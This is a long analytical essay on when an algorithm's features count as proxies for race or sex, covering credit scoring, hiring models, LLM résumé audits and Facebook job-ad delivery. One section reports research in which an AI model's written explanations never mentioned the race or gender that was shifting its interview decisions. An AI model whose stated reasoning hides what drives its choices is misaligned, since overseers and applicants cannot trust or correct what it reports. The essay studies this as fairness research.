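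They call the reconstruction of an excluded characteristic *triangulation*, and the ability to fit more complicated relationships *flexibility*. Flexibility can affect groups differently even if race does not help predict default once the permitted features are known. Suppose the default rate is 5% for people with no debts, 5% for people with one debt and 14% for people with two, and the three categories are equally common. The best-fitting straight line predicts rates of 3.5%, 8% and 12.5%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so it raises the predicted risk for people with two debts and lowers it for people with one. If members of one group are more likely to have two debts, their average predicted risk may rise relative to everyone else's, even though the model has not inferred who belongs to the group.

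In a VoxEU column, Fuster and colleagues reported that the unequal effects they found came mainly from flexibility rather than triangulation. These effects appeared in the interest rates that lenders offered to borrowers. Machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who got a mortgage.

This is good evidence against the idea that machine learning harms minority borrowers mainly by inferring their race. But it concerns only the effect of switching from an older kind of model, which may already have relied on proxies. In the loan example, there are only two zip codes, so logistic regression fits the data exactly and a more flexible model can't improve on it. Both models use zip code as a proxy and give it the same weight, so switching to machine learning would have no unequal effect.

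### A Finnish lender that scored gender and address

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender didn't ask about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the system gave him points for his gender, age, first language and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were among people who shared those traits. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

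Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. According to a reminder to banks from the country's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal held that lenders may not use gender in credit decisions under any circumstances. It found using native language particularly reprehensible, and thought that considering age might be acceptable mainly for young people.

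Svea Ekonomi openly used gender, as the aware models did in the Home Credit simulation, and women benefited in both cases. By the simulation's measure, using gender reduced discrimination, but the tribunal found that Svea Ekonomi's use of it discriminated against a man.

The system used gender, age and language directly, so the tribunal did not need the idea of a proxy. The tribunal also did not treat place of residence as a proxy for another attribute. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, lists residence among the grounds of discrimination and says that the tribunal found "direct multiple discrimination".

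Residence could also have been a proxy if the system calculated the points for each characteristic separately. A lender that did this in the loan population would find that people in B default 7.6 percentage points more often than people in A, and that members of group 1 default 8.4 points more often than members of group 0. Adding the two penalties would put members of group 1 in B 16 points above members of group 0 in A, although the real difference is 10. The penalty for living in B would include 3.6 points that are due to group membership, even though the model also had a separate penalty for group membership.

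Zip code seems to be a proxy in this model, because the model penalises people twice for the same group membership, once directly through the protected attribute and once through their zip code. This fits two of the three views. The third implies that zip code is not a proxy here, because it requires the protected attribute to be left out of the model.

### A student lender that scored colleges

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, had failed to guard against unfair lending. According to the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on their college's *Cohort Default Rate* until September 2017. This US Department of Education figure measures how often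 borrowers associated with a college default. The settlement does not mention race as an input.

The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised for their college's default rate, and that this was racial discrimination. Earnest denied breaking the law, and the parties settled without a trial. The settlement calls the effect disparate impact and does not use the word "proxy".

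According to the settlement, people chose the variables and their weights based on what they thought would predict default, so this was not a case of an algorithm finding a substitute for missing data on race. But a college's default rate may contain borrowed weight before anyone uses it in a model. In the loan population, each zip code's default rate is exactly what the blind model predicts for it. A lender that scored applicants by their zip code's default rate would therefore reproduce all of the borrowed weight without training a model. The same would be true of colleges if Black and white students at the same college defaulted at different rates.

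Because the model left out race, the view that a proxy requires the absence of the protected attribute and the view that the use of race is irrelevant give the same test here. On both, the college's default rate is a proxy if it was useful to Earnest partly because it tracked race. The alleged difference in penalties can't establish this, since it could also arise if colleges differed in how well they prepared students for work and race made no difference within a college. Default rates by race within each college would help settle this. On the view that a model must at least infer race, the default rate would also have to track race so closely that using it amounted to working out who is Black or Hispanic, which is harder to show.

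Earnest agreed not to use colleges' default rates or rankings as inputs to any present or future model. Removing features can shift weight to others that track race, but the settlement also requires Earnest to test its lending models for fairness every year. Earnest also had to drop a rule that automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder, which the attorney general said risked discriminating by national origin.

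### Screening features before there is a model

Lenders can also test a feature before they use it. The online lender Upstart has published one such test, and Sharma, who works there, proposed a very different one in a November 2026 paper. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Sharma does not say in the paper whether Upstart uses them.

Sharma's test, which judges a feature by its most revealing value or range of values, lets the lender choose how much evidence to require, expressed as a number k by which the feature must multiply the odds of membership. If a group makes up a share π of the population, the test flags the feature when the group's share among people in some range is at least

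kπ / (1 − π + kπ).

In the loan population, living in B multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. Sharma uses k = 19 in some examples and k = 3 in another. With k = 19, the threshold is a 95% share of group 1 in B, and zip code passes because the share is 80%. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the test flags zip code.

The test ignores the outcome, Y, so it can't show why a feature is useful. Its result for zip code would be the same even if the two groups defaulted equally often within each zip code, and it could flag the sickle-cell test even in a model that predicts sickle-cell disease. Sharma lets lenders consider expert judgement when they choose k, and notes that lenders already accept credit scores, which differ between demographic groups.

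Other definitions start from how well a feature predicts the outcome. The Federal Reserve definition requires all of a proxy's predictive power to come through group membership. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* requires only that the feature lose *most* of its predictive power within groups. In its example, a model learns that people named James and Mary repay less often than people named Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were popular names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the names indicate age. Among people of the same age, they don't predict repayment.

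| Test | Result for zip code in the loan population | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve definition | Still adds 0.04 to the risk of default within each group | No |
| Upstart's published test | Loses 47% of the difference in default rates, or 56% of the correlation with default | Depends on the measure |
| Sharma's test with k = 19 | Multiplies the odds of membership by 4 | No |
| Sharma's test with k = 3 | Multiplies the odds of membership by 4 | Yes |

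None of these tests checks whether the lender's model uses race. Upstart considers this an advantage, because its test can detect a proxy that a model does not yet use but might learn to use later. In this respect, the tests fit the view that whether a model uses the protected attribute is irrelevant.

These tests still require data on race. Upstart doesn't ask applicants for their race but estimates it from their surnames and addresses, which can make a test misleading when the feature being tested is itself an address. Suppose a lender guessed people's group from zip code alone, labelling everyone in B as group 1 and everyone in A as group 0. Zip code would not vary within either labelled group, so it could not help predict default there and would look like a pure proxy, whatever its real connection with default. Sharma warns that estimates based on location also make his test unreliable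 for zip codes, the usual example of a proxy for race.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

A lender that finds a proxy usually removes it and loses whatever it contributed to the predictions. Sharma proposes keeping the feature but adding a correction to each person's value. A second model, the *adjuster*, calculates the correction from that person's other features. The adjuster has data on the protected attribute only during training, when it uses the data to search for corrections that make the feature a weaker indicator of that attribute without changing the feature more than necessary.

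Sharma tried this on a model that uses Californian census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. With k = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because people in that category made up about 29% of the least educated people but 12% of the population. One version of the adjuster reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that the model would have lost if education were removed.

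The adjuster relies on the other features to provide some information about group membership, because nothing else indicates whose values to correct. In a sense, it therefore uses an inferred version of the protected attribute to hide that attribute. In the loan population, zip code is the only feature, so the adjuster would have no other features from which to infer group membership and could only add the same amount to everyone's value.

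The lending model may also be able to undo the correction. Suppose the adjuster replaces P with P + 2X, where X is another feature that the model receives. A model that adds up weighted features can give the corrected feature whatever weight P had before and subtract twice that weight from X's weight, and its predictions will be the same as with the original P. More complicated corrections are harder to undo, but the lending model always has the features the adjuster used to calculate them. Sharma says the method deals only with what each feature reveals by itself, and that several features together may still reveal group membership. So the corrected feature can pass the test even though the model's inputs together contain as much information about the group as before.

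## Does a hiring model that recognises sex or race from a résumé use it?

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) reported that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The software had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and changed the software to treat the terms neutrally. It abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination, according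 to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

These features differ in how closely they are related to sex. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and 2% of the women and none of the men went to one of the two colleges. A penalty for attending them then falls only on women, but 98% of women escape it. Sharma's test, which is based on a feature's most revealing value, would flag the college feature at any setting. On the two-way measure that Datta and colleagues use, however, the association between the colleges and sex is only about 0.009, compared with 0.16 for zip code and group in the loan example. The penalty affects the colleges' graduates much as a penalty for being a woman would, but the software could not use the colleges to sort applicants by sex.

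The word "women's" is similar, although a man who coaches a women's team might also use it. A verb such as "executed" reveals little alone, but many such verbs together might reveal a lot. Making a few known terms neutral would not stop those verbs from doing so.

It is also unclear why the software penalised the women's colleges. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, suggests that few existing Amazon engineers had attended them. Software that favours résumés like those of existing engineers might mark down any college that few of them attended, even a mixed one. Comparing the women's colleges with mixed colleges that were equally rare among Amazon's engineers would help to show whether sex mattered, though the women's colleges may have been rare because Amazon had hired mostly men.

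### Sex in training but not in prediction

An employer could try to prevent such bias by training a model with data on sex but withholding that data when the model scores applicants. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can go wrong. They invented 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. The men have about 11 years of experience on average and the women about 5, and the women have longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience, with the chance of being hired close to zero at 5 years, 50% at 10.2 and 99% at 12.

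An ordinary model trained on these records ignored hair length and hired far more men than women. Lipton and colleagues then trained a model with a limit on how strongly its scores could correlate with sex. This model hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. Because of hair length, it rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and hired several long-haired men with less.

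The constraint required the model to favour women, and hair length was the only feature that could help identify them. A model that took sex as an input could instead set a separate cut-off for each sex and hire the most experienced people in each. It would give hair length no weight, so the constrained model gives hair length weight only because it is a proxy for sex.

The view that a feature is a proxy only if the model does not use the protected attribute is ambiguous, because "use" may or may not include use in training. In this example, the constrained model does not use sex when it scores applicants, so hair length can be a proxy if only scoring counts. But training did use sex, and without it the model would have ignored hair length. If training counts too, hair length is not a proxy, even though the model uses it only to stand in for sex.

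Applying the condition only to prediction seems more sensible. Even so, knowing when a model uses T does not reveal whether it relies on a proxy:

| Model | T used in training? | T used in prediction? | Effect on the possible proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring model | No | No | Ignores hair length |
| Constrained hiring model | Yes | No | Uses hair length because it tracks sex |
| Averaged loan model | Yes | No | Removes zip code's borrowed weight |
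| Hiring model with separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes | Ignores hair length |

The constrained hiring model and the averaged loan model use T at the same stage, but this creates a proxy in the hiring model and removes one from the loan model.

Looking only at outcomes would not help either. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher argues against asking whether a decision-maker "used" a protected characteristic, and would instead presume discrimination when a model's classifications reveal too much about people's sex or race. The constrained model hires men and women at almost the same rate, so its decisions reveal almost nothing about sex. It would pass this test even though it rejects experienced women for having short hair.

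Lipton and colleagues argue that if an applicant's other features reveal sex exactly, a constrained model should be "no less legally suspect" than one that takes sex as an input. Such a model is much like the lender who infers race with a line of code. If the features reveal sex only partly, the model helps people who resemble women and harms people who resemble men, whatever their sex.

They found this with real applications too, from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they simulated past bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.59. With the constraint, the model rejected 43 students it would otherwise have admitted, including 5 women whose other features made them look like male applicants.

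The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for women and men raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a constrained model might equalise admissions by favouring applicants interested in human-computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, over those interested in machine learning.

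An AUC of 0.59 is not much better than guessing, so we can hardly say that this model inferred anyone's gender. But it changed its decisions using features that correlated with gender, and did so because of that correlation. This is a good reason not to require inferred use before calling a feature a proxy.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

Language models can read a whole résumé as text, so it is harder to say whether they receive the protected attribute as an input. "Mrs." explicitly indicates an applicant's sex, a first name usually reveals it, and a hobby may be only weak evidence of it.

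*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that race and gender were still quite predictable from application materials without names, pronouns, titles or colleges. Tan and colleagues used language models to infer ethnicity from anonymised résumés and also tested which details mattered. They measured accuracy by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For ethnicity, the score was 0.13 without any cultural details and about 0.97 with languages alone. Gender depended on more details, with the score rising from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

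How much a résumé reveals depends on who wrote it and which cues they included. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the listed languages the same for everyone, and models still identified the intended group about 76% of the time. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used German résumés written by language models and found that gender was easy to recover and ethnicity was not, the opposite of what Tan and colleagues found. One of the best signs of a woman's résumé was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist.

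All of this concerns capacity, not whether models act on the information when deciding whom to interview.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Researchers test whether race or sex affects a model's decision by giving it two versions of the same application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) changed only the name and asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call each applicant. Its test for race used 24,024 pairs per model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated applicants' race, gender and disability outright, and tested 29 models on 177 occupations. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles,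 pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words.

| Study | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to call the applicant | GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Later models showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whom to hire | Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others |
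| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Average estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher than for women |

Which group is favoured can depend on the decision as well as the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less.

If changing only the name changes the decision, the reason may not be race or sex, because names also suggest things like education and income. Wang and colleagues found that newer models mostly favour the same groups when told an applicant's race and sex directly as when the name suggests them, which makes race and sex a likely explanation for the effect of names in those models.

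Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human norms. This training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large. These advantages therefore have a different cause from the bias in Amazon's tool, which copied a pattern in past CVs. Comparing a feature's weight with and without T assumes that the model is fitted to an outcome such as default, but a language model asked for a yes or no may not have been fitted to any record of who did the job well.

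Results differ for hiring software in actual use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US standards. The study used real applicants rather than matched pairs, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the algorithms used race or something correlated with it.

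### Removing race from inside the model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed both the inputs to language models and the models' internal representations. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each person. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

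With short prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) later found a similar preference for women in five models given Japanese résumés, and instructions to be fair did not remove it.

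The models' explanations did not help detect this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 of the résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning on those résumés never mentioned either.

For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists over invented scenarios involving people from one group, subtracted the average for another group and rescaled the difference to get a direction, u, of length 1. The product v·u measures how far v lies towards one group or the other. They replaced v with

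v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. This puts every applicant at the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. They did this for race and gender together, throughout the model. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

In a further test, Karvonen and Marks used colleges instead of names. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, either for Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or for Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap.

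This is some of the best evidence that a model can infer race and act on it. If the models had favoured Howard and Morehouse only for their academic reputation, removing a direction found from names in unrelated scenarios would probably not have reduced that preference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The direction might also capture something else that names suggest, such as social class.

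The edit also seems to have changed more than race and gender. In the realistic test, it raised the share of applicants that Gemma-3 12B accepted by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Even if the gaps for race and gender had each been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points, assuming the two gaps add together.

The method resembles Datta and colleagues' test of whether an intermediate calculation is influential. But they also require the calculation to be closely equivalent to T, and closing a gap does not show that it is.

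### Representing race without acting on it

A model can represent race without race affecting its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Approval rates were about equal, but the difference between the two versions grew inside the main model, Gemma-3 12B, as it processed them. By adding that difference back at certain points inside the model, the researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions they tested.

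But they added up to 40 times the average difference between the two versions, which may be far more than any real name would produce. Adding a signal shows that it *could* affect a decision. To test whether it already does, one has to remove it, as Karvonen and Marks did. In the ordinary sense of the word, these mortgage models do not "use" race. They might start to, though, since Tripathy and Buckmann were able to make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 additional numbers in a single layer.

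Race might also affect hiring decisions through the model's estimate of a candidate's expertise. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, identified a direction that represents how expert a person is, and found that race, gender and income could shift people along it even when the models' answers showed no gap. In a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, pushing Gemma-2 2B towards "expert" raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 25%. A model could therefore disadvantage a group by underestimating its members' expertise, even if no later step uses race.

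### One feature or many

Closing a gap by editing a model doesn't show how the model carried the information. Karvonen and Marks changed a single direction for race in each layer, at every word, so their result doesn't identify which words or layers mattered.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, needed many more dimensions. They searched two small models for the part that changes a decision the way changing the applicant's name does. The best results came from 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma 2B and 1,000 of the 3,072 in LLaMA 3.2 3B. Averaging this part across races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when they reworded the prompt. A quarter or a third of a model's dimensions may well contain much besides race, so this does not prove that race itself is spread that widely.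 Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for specific features that explained the racial difference in their mortgage model and found none.

The features are easier to separate on the résumé itself. Keita and colleagues compared the effects of names, titles and pronouns with those of words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a test on 300 résumés, names, titles and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap where their effect was detectable. Replacing the female-coded words with the male-coded ones raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role.

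These words are harder to classify than a name. A model might score a résumé higher for "decisive" because the word suggests a man, or because it describes a useful trait in a manager. Keita and colleagues chose words that fit stereotypes, so their experiment shows that the words matter but doesn't show why.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, first classify education and experience as legitimate qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. They then estimate how much of the effect of race or gender on a résumé's score passes through each. This can reveal problems that a total would hide. If a group gained 3 points through its qualifications and lost 3 through its names, for example, its average score would look fair. But the method relies on the initial classification, which Yu and colleagues describe as only one plausible choice. Work experience counts as a qualification even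 if, as in a model with borrowed weight, part of its effect on the score comes from its correlation with sex.

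## Can outsiders tell whether a job-listing algorithm uses sex or race?

Researchers can inspect and edit the internals of a small language model, but nobody outside Meta, Facebook's parent company, can do that to the system that decides which users see a job ad. An outsider can usually learn only who saw the ad. The platform often knows users' sex because they have stated it, so if an ad for a mechanic's job is shown mostly to men, the system may have used sex, something that stands in for sex, or both. Facebook's response to one complaint did not say which. A spokesperson said the system "takes into account different kinds of information", in a reply published by Global Witness, a British campaign group.

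Three hypothetical platforms each show a listing for a mechanic's job to 6% of their male users and 2% of their female users. Half of each platform's users are men, so men make up 75% of the people who see it. On each platform, 60% of the men and 20% of the women follow pages about cars.

| What the platform uses | Chance of seeing the ad | Effect of changing only a user's stated sex |
|---|---|---|
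| Sex only | 6% for men, 2% for women | 4 points |
| Car pages only | 10% for followers, 0% for everyone else | None |
| Both | 1%, plus 5 points for followers and 2 points for men | 2 points |

Under the target-unused condition, following car pages can be a proxy for sex on the platform that uses only car pages, but not on the one that also uses sex. An auditor who knows only that the audience is 75% male can't tell these platforms apart, so can't apply the condition. Kirkpatrick remarks that job-listing algorithms may use postal codes as proxies for race. The same problem arises there, because an outsider could not easily have checked whether those algorithms also used race.

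Skewed delivery is not enough evidence for the rival views either. Someone who considers the use of sex irrelevant still has to find out whether car pages influence delivery, and why, but can stop once they find an effect. The target-unused condition instead requires evidence that sex has *no* effect. No outside experiment can fully provide this, because it cannot distinguish a very small effect from none. Ignoring trivial effects would help, but it would bring back the arbitrary cut-off that weakened the condition earlier.

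### What skewed delivery reveals

Ad delivery can be skewed even if the advertiser tries to reach everyone. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied Facebook ads with highly inclusive targeting settings and found that the advertiser's budget and the ad's content each affected the skew.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed ad delivery. The first is the platform's prediction of who will find an ad relevant, which may explain why bodybuilding ads in the 2019 audit went to an audience that was over 80% male. The second is that groups actually respond to some ads at different rates. The third is competition between advertisers, which can skew delivery even if the platform handles the job ad the same way for everyone.

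For example, an employer might offer the same price to reach any user, while other advertisers outbid it for half of the women but only a quarter of the men. The ad then reaches 75% of the men and 50% of the women, and its audience is 60% male. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recounts a similar real case, in which Lambrecht and Tucker found in 2019 that women saw fewer ads for careers in science and technology despite gender-neutral targeting. Corpus and Koenecke explain that women cost more to reach. Handling such an ad need not involve a proxy for sex on any of the three views, although the other advertisers may well have aimed their ads at women.

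Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ruled out some of these explanations in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They advertised pairs of real jobs requiring similar qualifications to the same audience at the same time. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is qualified then affect both ads in much the same way. If one ad still reaches a larger share of men, the platform's predictions are the likely reason. The researchers found a statistically significant skew by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

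That is good evidence that qualifications don't fully explain Facebook's skew. It doesn't show which data the predictions used, because a system that relied on stated sex and one that relied on clicks or page follows could produce the same result.

A more recent audit shows that the platform's own record of gender can be ambiguous. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses. Between April and November 2024, the agency's Google Search ads went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and such labels can come from a user's own settings or from browsing behaviour. The label is the protected attribute itself if the user stated a gender; otherwise it is a guess from other data, and a system that acts on it makes inferred use of gender. If ad delivery relies on the label, the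 target-unused condition may therefore hold for one user and fail for another with the same label.

Race is harder to audit because Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) built audiences from voter records, as earlier auditors had, so that they could infer race from location. The auditors thus use location as a proxy for race to check whether Meta's ad delivery differs by race.

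### Changing only the stated gender

An auditor who can create user profiles can measure what the table's last column describes. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, did this on China's four largest job boards. They created pairs of fictitious job seekers who differed only in gender and compared the jobs the boards recommended to each.

The differences were small but precisely estimated. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, asked for 0.9% less experience and came from smaller firms. Their descriptions also contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female content, such as requests for patience.

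An earlier version of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* reported a much larger difference in language, 0.58 standard deviations, but that figure covers only the jobs that a board recommended to one member of a pair and not the other. Such jobs made up 9.72% of recommendations in a still earlier account of the research, *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2021), so the man and the woman usually saw the same jobs. A difference of 0.58 in about a tenth of the jobs averages out at about 0.06 over all of them, which is close to the newer figure.

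The earlier version also concluded that the gaps came mainly from algorithms that match the content of jobs to workers' profiles and take declared gender as a direct input. The Facebook audits could not establish this because they varied the ad, not the user. The earlier version's conclusion means that an outsider can sometimes show that the target-unused condition fails, even if no outsider can show that it holds.

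The experiment can't detect proxies, though, because both members of a pair have the same work history, so any effect of work history cancels out. On the invented platform that uses both sex and car pages, this kind of test would find a difference of 2 points, although men's and women's chances of seeing the ad differ by 4 points. Real men and women have different work histories, so the gap between the jobs they see could be larger than the gap between Zhang and Kuhn's pairs.

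### The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook

Two European equality bodies have each ruled on Facebook's job ads after tests by Global Witness. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them for about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, published in October 2026.

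In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist job ad and men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic job ad, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports less extreme results for several countries combined, with audiences that were 90.9% men for jobs such as mechanic and 78.6% women for jobs such as preschool teacher.

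The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. The test results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. Bannor reports that the Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had reported differences between age groups. Dotto reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the ruling is not legally binding.

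Meta has partly answered whether gender was an input. MediaLaws reports that the company acknowledged that gender data *can* be part of the algorithm. Bannor, whose organisation brought the complaint, says Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm does use gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which ads.

The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens in Dutch) classed the discrimination as indirect, which is a little surprising given that admission. *Recruiter of computer?*, its guidance for employers, says that an algorithm discriminates directly if it selects on a protected characteristic such as sex. An algorithm that uses gender to decide who sees a vacancy seems to fit that description.

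The ruling and the guidance may still be consistent. The complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, and their evidence concerned who saw the ads, not why. Meta's statement that gender can be part of the algorithm also doesn't establish that gender affected these particular ads. But under the target-unused condition, Meta's admission would, awkwardly, have helped the company against a charge of proxy discrimination, because users' interests and location could not be proxies for gender if the algorithm did act on gender itself.

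On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination. Its decision, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, states that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". That wording would fit direct discrimination at least as well, and it does not show whether the system used gender as an input or relied on behaviour that differs between men and women. The Défenseur gave Meta three months to fix the problem, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling.

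A finding of indirect discrimination depends on the system's effect, so neither body had to work out which data produced the skew. The Dutch procedure also partly makes up for outsiders' inability to inspect the algorithm. They supply figures on who saw the ads, and the company, which can inspect it, has to explain those figures.

### Using race and sex to reduce skew

Meta also runs a system, the Variance Reduction System, that uses information about sex and race to make ad delivery *less* skewed. Meta agreed to build it in 2022 when it settled a US Department of Justice case about discriminatory housing ads, and later voluntarily extended it to ads for jobs and credit.

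Imana and colleagues explain how it works. The system first calculates each group's share of an ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appeared on someone's screen. It compares this with the group's share of all the ads that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. With d for the share of this ad and e for the share of all ads, the *variance* is

½ Σ |e − d|,

where the sum runs over the groups. If a mechanic's job has an audience that is 75% male and eligible men and women see equally many ads, the variance is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. A quarter of the impressions would have to move from men to women to remove the skew.

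Meta relies on users' stated sex. As part of a remedy for racial skew, it estimates race by combining evidence from surnames and zip codes, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In the invented loan population, living in zip code B multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by four. If 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, the odds for someone with that surname who lives in B are 7/3 × 4, a probability of about 90%.

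The system then changes an ad's bid for each user. Ads compete in an automatic auction, where a higher bid makes an ad more likely to appear. Meta's engineers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the part that adjusts the bids. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the company's paper on the method.

This part never receives an individual user's sex or race. It adjusts the bid up or down based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. To steer an ad towards women, it presumably relies on whatever in the summary distinguishes women from men. It resembles the hiring model that favoured long hair in that its designers use the protected attribute to measure the result and leave the model to find proxies.

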